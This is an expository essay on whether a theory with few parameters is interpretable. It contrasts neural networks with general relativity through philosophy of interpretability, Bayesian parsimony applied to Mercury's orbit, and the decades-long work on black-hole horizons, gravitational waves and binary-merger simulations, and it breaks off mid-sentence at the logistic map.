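# Is a Simple Theory an Interpretable One? General Relativity and the Limits of Counting Parameters

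## What is being compared: parameters, simplicity and interpretability

General relativity is the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915. It describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time, whereas Isaac Newton had described it as a force between masses. The theory's central law fits on one line and contains three physical constants. Large commercial artificial neural networks, by contrast, have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A neural network is a mathematical function that uses its weights to turn an input into a prediction, and a training procedure sets those weights from data.

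Researchers often blame that size for making it hard to explain how such a network reaches its predictions. But general relativity is hard to understand too. *Why is General Relativity so difficult?*, a post by the blogger telescoper answering a question asked around the theory's centenary in November 2015, gives a mathematical reason and a conceptual one. The mathematical reason is that the single line of notation stands for ten equations that a physicist has to solve together. The conceptual reason is that most people think of space as whatever lies between pieces of matter, which sounds like nothing at all, and it is hard to see how nothing could be curved. Neither reason involves the number of constants in the theory.

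Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, take it as an axiom that machine-learning models differ from classical ones only in size. They define a model as any fixed function $f_\theta(x)$ that yields a prediction from an input $x$ once its parameters $\theta$ are set. Newton's law of gravity, with one free parameter, and a neural network with billions both fit this definition. They class Newtonian gravity and general relativity together as interpretable because they consider both "(relatively) easy to compute and extract scientific information from". This is easy to justify for Newton's law, because forces are proportional to its one constant and a physicist can predict closed orbits from the form of the law without knowing the constant's value. Whether general relativity belongs in the same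 class depends a good deal on what "simple" and "interpretable" mean.

### The field equations

The University of Warwick's *Einstein Field Equations (General Relativity)* gives the law in its full form:

$$G_{\mu\nu} + \Lambda g_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\, T_{\mu\nu}$$

The equation means that the curvature of spacetime at a point is proportional to the energy, momentum and pressure there, apart from a small constant term. The left side describes geometry and the right side describes matter.

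The basic unknown is the metric tensor $g_{\mu\nu}$, a 4-by-4 table of numbers at each point of spacetime. It converts differences in coordinates into actual intervals of distance and time through the rule $ds^2 = g_{\mu\nu}\,dx^\mu dx^\nu$. The Einstein tensor $G_{\mu\nu}$ is $R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}R\,g_{\mu\nu}$. *Numerical Relativity and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves* (Eisenstein, 2018) explains for non-experts that the Ricci tensor $R_{\mu\nu}$ measures how far the geometry departs from the flat geometry of Euclid. The Ricci scalar $R$ is a single number for the curvature near a point. Both come from the metric and its first and second derivatives. The stress-energy tensor $T_{\mu\nu}$, on the other side of the equation, describes how much energy and momentum a place contains and how they flow.

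Newton's constant $G$ sets the strength of gravity, and $c$ is the speed of light. Einstein added the cosmological constant $\Lambda$ in 1917 so that his equations would allow a universe that neither grows nor shrinks, and he dropped it once astronomers had established that the universe expands. Cosmologists brought it back after the 1998 discovery that the expansion is speeding up. Its effect is negligible at the scale of a galaxy or below, and many textbooks leave it out.

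The factor $8\pi$ is not adjustable. In his *Lecture Notes on General Relativity*, Sean Carroll starts with an unknown constant of proportionality and then requires that the equations reproduce Newton's gravity for weak fields and slow bodies, which forces the value $8\pi G$ (in units where $c$ is 1). Special relativity already contains $c$, which leaves $G$, inherited from Newton, and $\Lambda$. A choice of units can even remove $G$ and $c$ from the equation. In *The Meaning of Einstein's Equation*, Baez and Bunn (2006) set $c = 8\pi G = 1$, omit $\Lambda$, and write $G_{\alpha\beta} = T_{\alpha\beta}$, then ask, "It looks simple, but what does it mean?"

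The one-line form of Einstein's equation stands for sixteen equations, because each of its two subscripts runs over four values, one for time and three for space. Swapping the subscripts changes nothing, so six of the sixteen are repeats and ten remain. *Does General Relativity Highlight Necessary Connections in Nature?* (2021) calls the one-line form "a rather dense way to summarize the laws". Four further relations, the Bianchi identities, hold in any curved geometry and link the ten equations to one another, so by Carroll's count only six are independent. This reduction is needed because physicists may label the points of spacetime with any coordinates they like, and ten independent equations for the ten unknown components of the metric would take that freedom away.

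The ten equations are coupled, which means they share unknowns and have to be solved together. They are also nonlinear because the gravitational field itself acts as a source of gravity, so the sum of two solutions is generally not a solution. In Newton's theory, by contrast, the gravitational potential of two stars is the sum of their individual potentials. Eisenstein notes that the equations of general relativity can contain thousands of terms when written out in full.

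The field equations also differ from a neural network in how they determine an answer. A network gives explicit steps for computing its output from its input, while the field equations give a condition that the metric must satisfy, and somebody still has to find a metric that satisfies it. Gambhir and colleagues allow for this by letting a model be the implicit solution of a mathematical procedure, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone working by hand.

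### Three senses of simplicity

*From Probability to Consilience* (2020), a study of what people value in explanations, says that simplicity "likely binds together multiple intuitions". Three of these intuitions are relevant to the comparison here.

One measure of simplicity is the number of free parameters, the values that a theory leaves open and that people must set from data. A neural network has roughly a billion times as many as general relativity.

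Another measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write a theory down in a stated language. Its theoretical limit is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes standards for explanations of how neural networks work, offers description length and Claude Shannon's measure of conciseness as possible improvements on the older notion of parsimony. Description length depends on the language chosen. Einstein's field equation is short for a reader who already has the tensor symbols and very long when written out in ordinary derivatives, although a program that defined the symbols and expanded them would be fairly short.

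The remaining sense is the number of independent assumptions. General relativity does well here too. Carroll's derivation uses four: the law relates tensors, so that it holds in any coordinates; the source of gravity is the stress-energy tensor; the geometric side contains nothing beyond second derivatives of the metric; and energy and momentum are conserved. Einstein once tried $R_{\mu\nu} = \kappa T_{\mu\nu}$, with $\kappa$ a constant, which satisfies every assumption except conservation. Adding conservation would force the trace of $T_{\mu\nu}$, a summary of the matter content, to have the same value in empty space as inside a star, which is absurd. Subtracting $\tfrac{1}{2}R\,g_{\mu\nu}$ from the left side makes the equation consistent with conservation without this restriction. The mathematician David Hilbert found a shorter derivation. He started from the Ricci scalar as the simplest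 choice, because it is the only independent scalar that can be built from the metric without going beyond second derivatives, and derived the field equations from it.

These senses often coincide, which is perhaps why writers switch between them. *Parsimony* in particular is used for several. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) uses the word for two computer methods that find equations in data. SINDy produces sparse equations by selecting a few terms from a library that the user supplies. MDLformer relies on the principle of minimum description length. A formula with a single term can have a coefficient thirty digits long, so the sparser of two equations may not have the shorter description. There are also other measures of simplicity.

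None of the three refers to a reader, so the link to understanding is a separate claim. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022), a taxonomy of statistical models, says only that more parsimonious models "tend to be easier to comprehend". Its standard examples of high parsimony are physical simulators with intractable likelihoods, which are models whose rules people can write down but whose probabilities they cannot practically calculate.

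### What interpretability means

*ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) starts from the definition of interpretability as the degree to which people can understand a model, which leaves most of the details unspecified. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) complained that papers regularly claimed their models were interpretable although the term had no agreed meaning, and split it into narrower ideas that can be checked.

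A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but says human cognition is limited enough that the vagueness spans only several orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work that one prediction takes. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions. A full tree twenty questions deep has about a million end points, but any single prediction takes only twenty questions.

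A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A node in a medical decision tree might represent "blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) might represent the strength of an association. Lipton warns against trusting such interpretations too far. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

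Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He argues from the limits of human cognition and did not test any readers. But Räz, who defends the interpretability of linear models, accepts the point about size and extends it to every kind of model, arguing that interpretability falls as the number of inputs grows.

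General relativity does better on some of Lipton's tests than on others. It decomposes well, since every symbol in the line above can be explained in a sentence. Its simulatability depends on the case. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published an exact solution for a single spherical mass without spin, and a student can calculate with it. There is no such formula for two black holes that spiral together and merge, so physicists need large computer simulations. Because a short program can take a very long time to run, the suggestion by Gambhir and colleagues that interpretability is analogous to description length needs some care, though they also count a user's ability to compute or approximate the model.

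### Models and the world, statements and consequences

Räz separates understanding *of* a model, which means knowing how its output responds to its input, from understanding *with* a model, which means using it to learn something about the world. The second kind requires the model to be accurate in the right way. Lipton retells a case in which people could have the first kind without the second. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. That feature was easy to understand, but the asthma patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have put them in danger.

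Räz draws on two proposals from the philosophy of science about what it takes to understand the model itself. On the first, people understand a model to the extent that they can reason about it, manipulate it and work out what would happen if things were different. On the second, they understand it if they can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating. Both require more than correct arithmetic. A comment on telescoper's post gives one person's experience of calculating without understanding. The commenter recalled knowing how to "turn the mathematical crank" when learning the mathematics of curved space, but having little intuition for it, and said that the Ricci tensor made sense only after reading Baez and Bunn.

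What Baez and Bunn offer is the whole of the field equations (without $\Lambda$) in a single English sentence. Take a small ball of freely falling particles, all at rest relative to one another. The rate at which the ball begins to shrink is proportional to its volume times the sum of the energy density at its centre and the pressures there in the three directions of space. In their units, with $V$ for the volume, $\rho$ for the energy density and $P$ for the pressures:

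$$\left.\frac{\ddot V}{V}\right|_{t=0} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\rho + P_x + P_y + P_z)$$

The only fine print is that this must hold for balls that start out with every possible velocity.

The consequences of this statement vary enormously in how hard they are to derive. It follows immediately that gravity attracts, because energy density is positive and so the ball shrinks. Baez and Bunn need about two pages of algebra to derive Newton's inverse-square law. A ball of instant coffee grains falling towards the Earth stretches vertically and narrows sideways, and in empty space the two effects must cancel so that the volume at first stays the same. But Baez and Bunn write that gravitational waves are "far from obvious" from the statement, and the orbit of Mercury or the bending of starlight by the Sun would be very hard to derive from it without the full tensor calculus. A reader may therefore understand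 the statement but be unable to derive most of its consequences.

People who study interpretability disagree about which of these things simplicity provides. Some hold that a short theory is understandable because it is short. In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) find that most researchers who search for equations by computer take this view, equating interpretability with sparsity. One could also hold that a short theory can have consequences too hard for people to follow. Rowan and Doostan themselves tie interpretability to mechanism and prior knowledge, which makes understanding depend on what the reader already knows.

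## The view that a short theory is an understandable one

The best argument that short theories are understandable is that people cannot hold much in their heads at once, so whatever they understand about a complicated world must be a compressed version of it. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, defines understanding in terms of compression. Roughly, one person understands a thing better than another if the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description.

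### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld illustrates the definition with a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. A trained logician memorises much less, perhaps the rules of the system and the general strategy of the proof, rebuilds the rest when needed, and can produce more than the student.

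Wilkenfeld measures length using the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total when its own length is added to the length of the details of the data it leaves out. For a long string that alternates between 0 and 1, the best description is "it alternates, starting with 0". The principle also protects against overfitting, which means treating random noise in a data set as a pattern, because a hypothesis that describes every accident of the data is itself long.

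Wilkenfeld himself raises gravity as an apparent counterexample. Newton's inverse-square law is simple, but one might think that nobody really understands it without relating it to the curvature of spacetime, which he calls "very far from simple", so understanding seems to add complexity. He answers that any mental state that counts as a person's understanding has to fit inside a human mind, which makes it simpler than the part of the world it is about. For example, somebody who understands heat as the motion of molecules does not need to recite the theorems of statistical mechanics. They need the general principles and a way to recover the details.

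This is a good argument that all understanding involves compression, but it doesn't follow that a compressed theory is an understood one. Wilkenfeld's definition requires both a short representation and a mental process that can unpack it. He is fairly generous about what counts as such a process. A scientist whose computer has frozen still understands her theory, because she knows how to set up the calculation and what kind of result to expect, and she remembers the results of earlier calculations. But a person who only knows which button starts the program does not understand much. By the same standard, a person who has memorised Einstein's field equation but knows no tensor calculus has the representation without the process.

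### Counting assumptions instead of skills

A second version of the view leaves out the reader's abilities. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, starts from a common definition of interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. For a scientific model, the "decision" is a prediction, and Scorzato takes its cause to be the full set of assumptions needed to reproduce it. Interpretability is then the inverse of what he calls epistemic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest statement of those assumptions. He places this preference for few assumptions in a tradition that runs from Galileo and Newton to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

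On this account, a theory can be interpretable even if nobody follows the steps from its assumptions to its predictions. Scorzato points out that most of our best theories would not count as interpretable if we had to follow those steps, since computers carry out millions of operations to derive the predictions. A few equations determine all those operations, and he thinks it is enough to grasp the equations. So general relativity is not less interpretable because physicists need a large simulation to predict how two black holes merge.

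Neural networks do badly by this measure, partly because they are large and partly because researchers do not know which details of the training process affect the outcome. Researchers therefore have to count every detail as an assumption, including the training data and the starting values of the weights. If someone found a few simple rules that guaranteed the same behaviour whatever the starting values, Scorzato would count only the rules.

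An obvious objection is that a clever choice of language can make any theory short. Scorzato gives the example of a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. Define a new quantity $\xi_0$ that measures the network's confidence, from 0 for certainly a cat to 1 for certainly a dog. The entire network then reduces to a rule with one parameter: the answer is "cat" if $\xi_0 < 1/2$ and "dog" otherwise. Nobody learns anything from this, and Scorzato excludes it by requiring that a theory's assumptions connect to quantities people can measure. People cannot measure $\xi_0$ by looking at a picture, because a change too small for them to see can move it from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Scorzato claims to have shown only that this easy short description fails, not that every short description of a network does.

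The measure doesn't vary with the user's skills, which makes it useful for comparing models but also means we can't learn much from it about human understanding. General relativity gets the same interpretability score for a professor of physics as for someone who has never seen a derivative. Scorzato also counts the background mathematics and physics on which a theory relies, so general relativity scores worse than it would on its one line of notation alone, though it shares most of that background with many other theories.

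### Why physics has short laws at all

Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, argues that people can learn physics only because its laws are sparse, meaning that they have far fewer parameters than there are experiments to describe. He considers a system of $N$ parts in which any group of parts may interact, each group with its own strength. There are about $2^N$ groups, so a system of 100 parts has around $10^{30}$ strengths to measure. A physicist would have to perform nearly every possible experiment to find them all, and the theory would be a look-up table of results with nothing left to predict.

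Restrictions that agree with what physicists observe reduce the number of parameters. If at most $k$ of the $N$ parts can interact at a time, the number grows only as $N^k$. For 100 parts that interact in pairs, it is 4,950. If the parts sit along a line and interact only with their neighbours, it falls to about 100. If the strength of the interaction is also the same everywhere, a system of any size needs only one parameter.

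Roberts's main example is the quantum theory of light and matter. Once physicists have measured the electric charge, they can predict the result of nearly any experiment in this area if they ignore the electron's small mass. He writes that physicists mean this kind of compression when they say that physics lets them understand something. He does not discuss general relativity in this count, but it satisfies the last two restrictions because its field equations relate curvature at a point to the matter at that point, and its constants have the same values everywhere.

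Roberts explains how people can find the laws of physics from a feasible number of experiments. Being able to reason with those laws afterwards is a different achievement, and he connects the two more by definition than by argument. He notes in a footnote that "simple" does not mean "trivial".

### How widely researchers assume the link

Rowan and Doostan based their conclusion about researchers who search for equations on sixteen papers on equation discovery and symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits data. They recorded what each paper meant by "interpretable". All sixteen relied on sparsity, meaning compact expressions built from familiar functions. Eight also relied on transparency, meaning that a reader can easily see from the expression how it behaves over a wide range of inputs. Only two also relied on mechanism, the physical meaning of the terms. In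 one of the sixteen papers, Champion and colleagues describe their models as "sparse and hence interpretable".

Rowan and Doostan often had to infer the meaning from context because the papers gave no definition, so another reader might classify a few of them differently. Also, the fact that sixteen papers share an assumption does not mean that they tested it. But the assumption seems common in the wider field. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) open their review, *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, by saying that simpler models capture only simple relations but that scientists find those relations relatively easy to interpret. They also cite critics of such claims, including Lipton.

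The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who work on small models, argue that complicated black-box models have led to mistakes in bail and parole decisions and in health care, and that simpler, interpretable models would be better. They report that simpler models of similar accuracy exist more often than people think, and they have a quick calculation that checks whether one could exist before anyone searches for it. Some of these models are small enough to memorise or print on an index card.

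This finding matters a lot in practice, because when an accurate small model is available, there is little to lose by preferring it. But the finding is about accuracy and size, and Rudin does not treat "small" and "interpretable" as synonyms. She says her definition of interpretability depends entirely on the domain, and she also advocates interpretable neural networks for computer vision. In political polling, for example, a model that adjusts for respondents' education is larger than one that does not, but it can be easier to explain and defend.

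### Parsimony as evidence: the orbit of Mercury

Another reason scientists like theories with few free parameters is that such theories are often more credible. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) traces the modern form of this idea to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys (not the Jefferys who co-wrote the paper). In 1921 they proposed giving a law a higher prior probability, meaning its probability before anyone sees the data, if it has fewer adjustable parameters. Adopting this rule comes close to assuming what it is meant to justify. Jeffreys wrote in 1939 that he did not know whether anyone would ever state the rule precisely enough to assign exact probabilities. It is also an open question whether parameters are the right thing to count.

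Jeffreys also had a better argument, which does not need a prior that favours simplicity. A theory with adjustable parameters can accommodate many different results, so it gives each a small probability. A theory with nothing to adjust gives a high probability to a narrow range of results. If the actual result falls in that range, Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shifts belief towards the theory that made the sharper prediction. That theory is also easier to refute, which is why the philosopher Karl Popper valued simplicity.

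Jefferys and Berger apply this to Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, advances by 5,599 arcseconds per century as seen from Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for about 5,025 of these and the pull of the other planets for another 531, which leaves around 43 that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers suggested an unseen planet, rings of matter around the Sun, or a slightly flattened Sun. They also suggested that gravity is inversely proportional to distance raised to the power $2+\varepsilon$ instead of exactly 2, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number they could choose to fit the data. An exponent of about 2.00000016 would account for the missing 43 arcseconds.

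General relativity has no such number to choose. It predicts 42.9 arcseconds per century for the previously unexplained advance, using the Sun's mass, the shape and size of Mercury's orbit, and constants that physicists had already measured in other ways. By the 1920s, astronomers had measured this advance as 41.6 arcseconds per century, with an uncertainty of 2.0.

To compare the theories, Jefferys and Berger need to know how probable each one made that measurement. For general relativity they can use a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.0 for measurement error. The adjustable Newtonian theory does not predict any particular value, so they have to supply a prior for what it might predict. They centre it on zero, which treats advances and retreats of the perihelion as equally likely and small departures from Newton as likelier than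 large ones. The standard deviation of its predictions is 50.04, which is what a spread of 50 in the theory and an error of 2.0 in the measurement give together. The probability densities at the measured value are then

$$p(41.6 \mid \text{Einstein}) = \frac{1}{2.0\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-(41.6-42.9)^2/(2\times 2.0^2)} \approx 0.161$$

$$p(41.6 \mid \text{adjustable Newton}) = \frac{1}{50.04\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-41.6^2/(2\times 50.04^2)} \approx 0.00564$$

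and the first is 28.6 times the second. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should end up with odds of 28.6 to 1 for Einstein, or a probability of about 97%. A sceptic who began at 10 to 1 against relativity should now favour it by nearly 3 to 1. For comparison, suppose a friend with a reputation for pranks tosses a coin that might have two heads. Five heads in a row favour the two-headed coin over a fair one by 32 to 1, so the evidence from Mercury is about that strong.

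Almost all of the 28.6 comes from the widths of the two distributions. The Newtonian predictions are spread over a range 25 times as wide as general relativity's, and this alone contributes a factor of 25. If astronomers set $\varepsilon$ to its best value, the adjustable theory fits the measurement slightly better than general relativity does. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of 50. With a bell curve centred on zero, no spread brings the ratio below about 27.8.

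Parsimony therefore made general relativity more credible, but not easier to understand. The calculation uses one number from Einstein's theory, 42.9, and would give the same result if that number had come from a black box. For most people, general relativity is harder to understand than the losing theory, even though it has fewer free parameters. Anyone who has learned the inverse-square law at school can see what it means to change the exponent slightly, while deriving 42.9 from the field equations takes a good deal of advanced mathematics.

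### What people can do with a short law

A defender of the view can accept all this and still say that short laws give people opportunities for understanding that long ones do not, such as the chance to inspect them. Rowan and Doostan imagine an experimenter who loads the free end of a beam with a force $F$ and measures the displacement $u$. A sparse regression gives the formula $u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$, where both coefficients are positive. A little algebra shows that beyond $F = \lambda_1/2\lambda_2$ the formula predicts less bending as the load increases. An engineer would suspect an artefact and stop trusting the formula there. A network trained on the same measurements could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

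People can also reuse a short law. Scorzato notes that scientists expect a parameter to keep the same value wherever it appears, and treat a large discrepancy as a failure of the theory. $G$ is the same in calculations about Mercury and black holes, so a student who learns what it does in one learns something about the other. By contrast, engineers who adapt a neural network to a new task usually retrain it and do not require the weights to stay near their old values. Scorzato adds that a simple theory can be adjusted in fewer small ways when it fails, so it is clearer what has to change.

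Perhaps the most important advantage of a short law is that somebody may later derive it from something deeper. Rowan and Doostan accept this even though they reject sparsity as a definition of interpretability. They compare two learned descriptions of a substance that drifts and spreads through a fluid: an equation with a drift term and a spreading term, and a neural network. Neither is interpretable to a person who does not recognise the terms. But a physicist could one day derive the equation from the conservation of mass, while there is little hope of deriving the network's long chain of nested functions. Their historical example is Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were short enough for Newton to derive from his mechanics and his law of gravity. By Rowan and Doostan's count, that took about 70 years, and Kepler himself had no idea why his laws held.

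## The view that a short theory can have consequences too hard to follow

A person can know what every symbol in a short law means without knowing what the law implies. Working out those implications can take even longer than it took to get from Kepler's laws to Newton's.

Einstein (1934) made a similar remark about physics in general in *On the Method of Theoretical Physics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in June 1933. He divided a physical theory into basic concepts, laws that relate them, and conclusions that people deduce from the laws. Only the conclusions have to agree with experience, and deducing them takes up nearly all of any textbook. Einstein wanted the concepts and laws to be as few and as simple as possible, but he noticed that the distance in thought between them and the conclusions "grows larger and larger, the simpler the logical structure becomes".

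He offered no measure of this distance and no argument that it must always grow. He was explaining why physicists had stopped believing that they could derive their basic concepts from experience. Still, there is reason to expect the pattern, because a reader can look up a result in a table of every experiment but has to work it out from an equation that replaces the table. Experts had the equation of general relativity from 1915 and needed decades to work out some of its most important consequences.

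### The Schwarzschild radius, 1916 to 1960

Schwarzschild's solution of 1916 describes the spacetime around a single spherical mass. Zenginoğlu (2025), in *Bridging time across null horizons*, gives it in the form that the physicist Johannes Droste found independently and that textbooks now use:

$$ds^2 = -\left(1-\frac{2M}{r}\right)dt^2 + \frac{dr^2}{1-2M/r} + r^2\,d\omega^2$$

Here $M$ is the mass, $t$ and $r$ are coordinates for time and distance from the centre, and $d\omega^2$ covers the angles, in units where $G$ and $c$ are 1. At $r = 2M$ the first coefficient is zero and the second involves dividing by zero. This value of $r$ is the Schwarzschild radius, about 3 kilometres for the Sun. For four decades, most physicists thought it was a singularity, a place where the theory breaks down. Norton (2024), in *Einstein Against Singularities*, quotes a 1921 textbook in which the physicist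 Max von Laue wrote that no change of coordinates could remove the singularity and that it "lies entirely in the nature of things".

The formula also seems to imply that nothing can reach this radius. Light follows paths on which $ds^2 = 0$, so light heading straight inwards has speed $dr/dt = -(1-2M/r)$. This is half its normal speed at $r = 4M$, about a hundredth at $r = 2.02M$, and zero at $r = 2M$. The light therefore takes an infinite time $t$ to arrive, and so does a falling stone.

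But $t$ is a label, and the stone's own clock shows something else. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, a stone that started from rest far away falls from four Schwarzschild radii to one in about 46 millionths of a second by its own clock. A different time coordinate, $T$, which agrees with the clocks of such falling bodies, makes this visible in the formula:

$$ds^2 = -\left(1-\frac{2M}{r}\right)dT^2 + 2\sqrt{\frac{2M}{r}}\;dT\,dr + dr^2 + r^2\,d\omega^2$$

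Now nothing becomes infinite at $r = 2M$. Light and matter pass inwards smoothly but cannot come back out, which is why physicists today call the surface an event horizon.

Paul Painlevé and Allvar Gullstrand each published this second formula in 1921, but neither realised that it described the same spacetime as Schwarzschild's. Gullstrand sat on the Nobel committee, and Zenginoğlu writes that he rejected general relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit because he misunderstood the freedom to choose coordinates. Arthur Eddington found another well-behaved formula in 1924 and also missed the connection. In 1933 Georges Lemaître showed that the singularity was fictitious, but few physicists took this up. David Finkelstein rediscovered Eddington's version in 1958, and in 1960 Martin Kruskal and George Szekeres independently published coordinates that cover the whole spacetime. According to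 *Martin David Kruskal* (2017), a biographical memoir, Kruskal had shown his result to the physicist John Wheeler in 1956 or 1957.

This took so long partly because the coordinates of general relativity have no direct meaning. Unlike the squares on graph paper, they give distances only through the metric, so a fault in the coordinates can look like a fault in spacetime. Lines of longitude have such a fault at the North Pole, where they all meet even though the ground there is ordinary. Schwarzschild's $t$ likewise gives infinitely many values to what modern physicists consider a single event.

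Norton points out that Einstein, Schwarzschild and Droste all assumed a static solution, reasonably expecting that the field of a body like the Sun would not change over time. This assumption made the theory's consequences even harder to follow, because no static formula can cover both the outside and the inside of the horizon without a singularity.

### Whether gravitational waves are real, 1916 to 1957

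Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 from a simplified version of his equations that kept only the terms proportional to a small disturbance. Sperhake (2026), in *The Era of Precision in Computational Models of Gravitational Waves*, gives two reasons why physicists doubted for the next 40 years that the waves were real.

One reason was again the coordinates. If a surveyor maps a pond with a grid that wobbles, the recorded position of every leaf will oscillate even if the water is still. A wave in the metric could likewise have been an artifact of the coordinates. The other reason was nonlinearity. Dropping the nonlinear terms makes the equations solvable, but a solution of the simplified equations may not be close to any solution of the full ones.

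In 1936 Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen looked for an exact solution of the full equations with flat wavefronts. They ran into singularities, and Einstein became convinced that the full theory contained no gravitational waves. As *A road map for Feynman's adventures in the land of gravitation* (2021) reports, these singularities were artefacts of the coordinates, so this was the same mistake as in the Schwarzschild case. After the error was discovered, Einstein and Rosen found an exact solution for waves that spread out from the axis of an infinite cylinder. But in 1955 Rosen was still arguing that these waves carried no energy, which would mean they could not affect anything.

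Another argument against gravitational waves from stars was conceptual. *Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity* describes how Hermann Bondi, a leading relativist, put it in the 1950s. If a person waves two masses about, muscles push the masses off their free-fall paths, and they clearly emit gravitational waves, though very weak ones. Two stars orbiting each other, however, are always in free fall, and Leopold Infeld and Adrian Scheidegger had concluded that bodies in free fall do not radiate. If they were right, orbiting stars, the most promising astronomical sources of gravitational waves, would emit none.

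Most physicists accepted that gravitational waves exist after a conference at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, from 18 to 23 January 1957. Felix Pirani showed how to describe a wave using quantities that observers can measure. Richard Feynman then gave the sticky bead argument, in which two beads slide along a rod with a little friction. A passing wave changes the distance between the beads, while the stiff rod largely keeps its length, so the beads rub against the rod and warm it. The energy that heats the rod can only have come from the wave.

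The argument works because relabelling points cannot remove heat. It is also short and uses only mathematics that physicists had in 1916. *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016) quotes a letter in which Feynman recalled his surprise that the conference had spent a whole day on the issue and that "'experts' were confused". Bondi, a former sceptic, soon published his own version. Physicists agreed about the full nonlinear theory a few years later, when Bondi, Rainer Sachs and others calculated the effects of the radiation without approximations.

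### The merger of two black holes, 1964 to 2005

In Newton's theory, the problem of two bodies that attract each other has an exact answer of one line. Sperhake (2014), in *The numerical relativity breakthrough for binary black holes*, derives it as

$$r = \frac{r_0}{1+\varepsilon\cos\theta}$$

where $r$ is the distance between the bodies, $\theta$ is the angle of the line between them, and $r_0$ and $\varepsilon$ depend only on the masses, the energy and the angular momentum. This covers every possible orbit. The problem is much harder in general relativity, which has no point masses, because a mass squeezed into a small enough space becomes a black hole. The two bodies also lose energy to gravitational waves, so they spiral inwards and merge.

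A computer can approximate the answer by starting from a snapshot of space and calculating the next moment, then the one after that. In the early 1960s, Richard Arnowitt, Stanley Deser and Charles Misner split the ten equations into six that move the snapshot forward in time and four constraints that every snapshot must satisfy. If the first snapshot satisfies the constraints, then under the exact equations all later ones do too.

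Susan Hahn and Richard Lindquist made the first attempt in 1964, simulating two black holes that start at rest and should fall together. They computed a few dozen steps. *Probing Strong Field Gravity Through Numerical Simulations* (2015) reports that they stopped at a time of about $m/2$, where $m$ is a mass they calculated from the size of the holes, because the numerical errors had grown too large. For holes as heavy as the Sun, this is about two and a half millionths of a second. The coordinate distance between the holes had increased, which was another effect of the labels. Later simulations confirmed that the holes do fall together.

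Simulations on faster computers in the 1970s had the same instabilities. In 1978 Larry Smarr and James York found one of the causes by studying a single black hole, for which the right answer was already known. With the simplest choice of time coordinate, part of the simulated space falls into the singularity at the centre after a time of exactly $\pi$ (in units of the hole's mass), and the program crashes. They recommended a coordinate that lets time pass more slowly near the singularity. With it, physicists simulated a short head-on collision and estimated that 0.1% of the total mass escapes as gravitational waves, which was correct to within a factor of about two.

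In 1993 more than 40 researchers at 10 American institutions began the Binary Black Hole Grand Challenge. They simulated head-on collisions, but every longer simulation became unstable, whatever coordinates or numerical methods they tried. By the late 1990s mathematicians had found that the six equations everyone had been using were in general not well posed, which means that an arbitrarily small error in the starting data could produce an arbitrarily large error in the result. Computers always round their numbers, so they could not solve these equations reliably.

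One law can have both good and bad versions. Sperhake compares this to squaring both sides of $x = 2$, which gives $x^2 = 4$ and allows a second solution, $-2$. Yvonne Choquet-Bruhat had proved in 1952 that Einstein's equations are well posed in a form called harmonic, but that form also fixes the coordinates, and physicists needed to adapt the coordinates to moving black holes.

Frans Pretorius presented the first successful simulation of an orbit and merger at a workshop in Banff, Canada, in April 2005. He used a generalised harmonic form that allowed other coordinates, left out a region inside each black hole, and added terms that suppress violations of the constraints. A toy equation shows how such terms can help without changing the physics. Let $C$ measure how badly a snapshot violates a constraint, and suppose it follows $\dot C = aC$ with $a$ positive. Any rounding error then grows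 exponentially. Subtracting $\kappa C$ from the right side gives $\dot C = (a-\kappa)C$, and the error dies away if $\kappa > a$. A true solution has $C = 0$ throughout, so it satisfies both equations.

Within months, groups at the University of Texas at Brownsville and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had solved the same problem in a different way. Their programs calculated across the singular points instead of cutting out the interiors of the black holes. This worked surprisingly well, and physicists needed further research to explain why. They had solved the two-body problem 90 years after Einstein completed the theory.

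### Short rules outside relativity

General relativity is mathematically demanding, so one might blame the mathematics and not the gap between a law and its consequences. But the same gap appears in rules that a child could follow. The logistic map, a crude model of how an animal population changes from year to year, is

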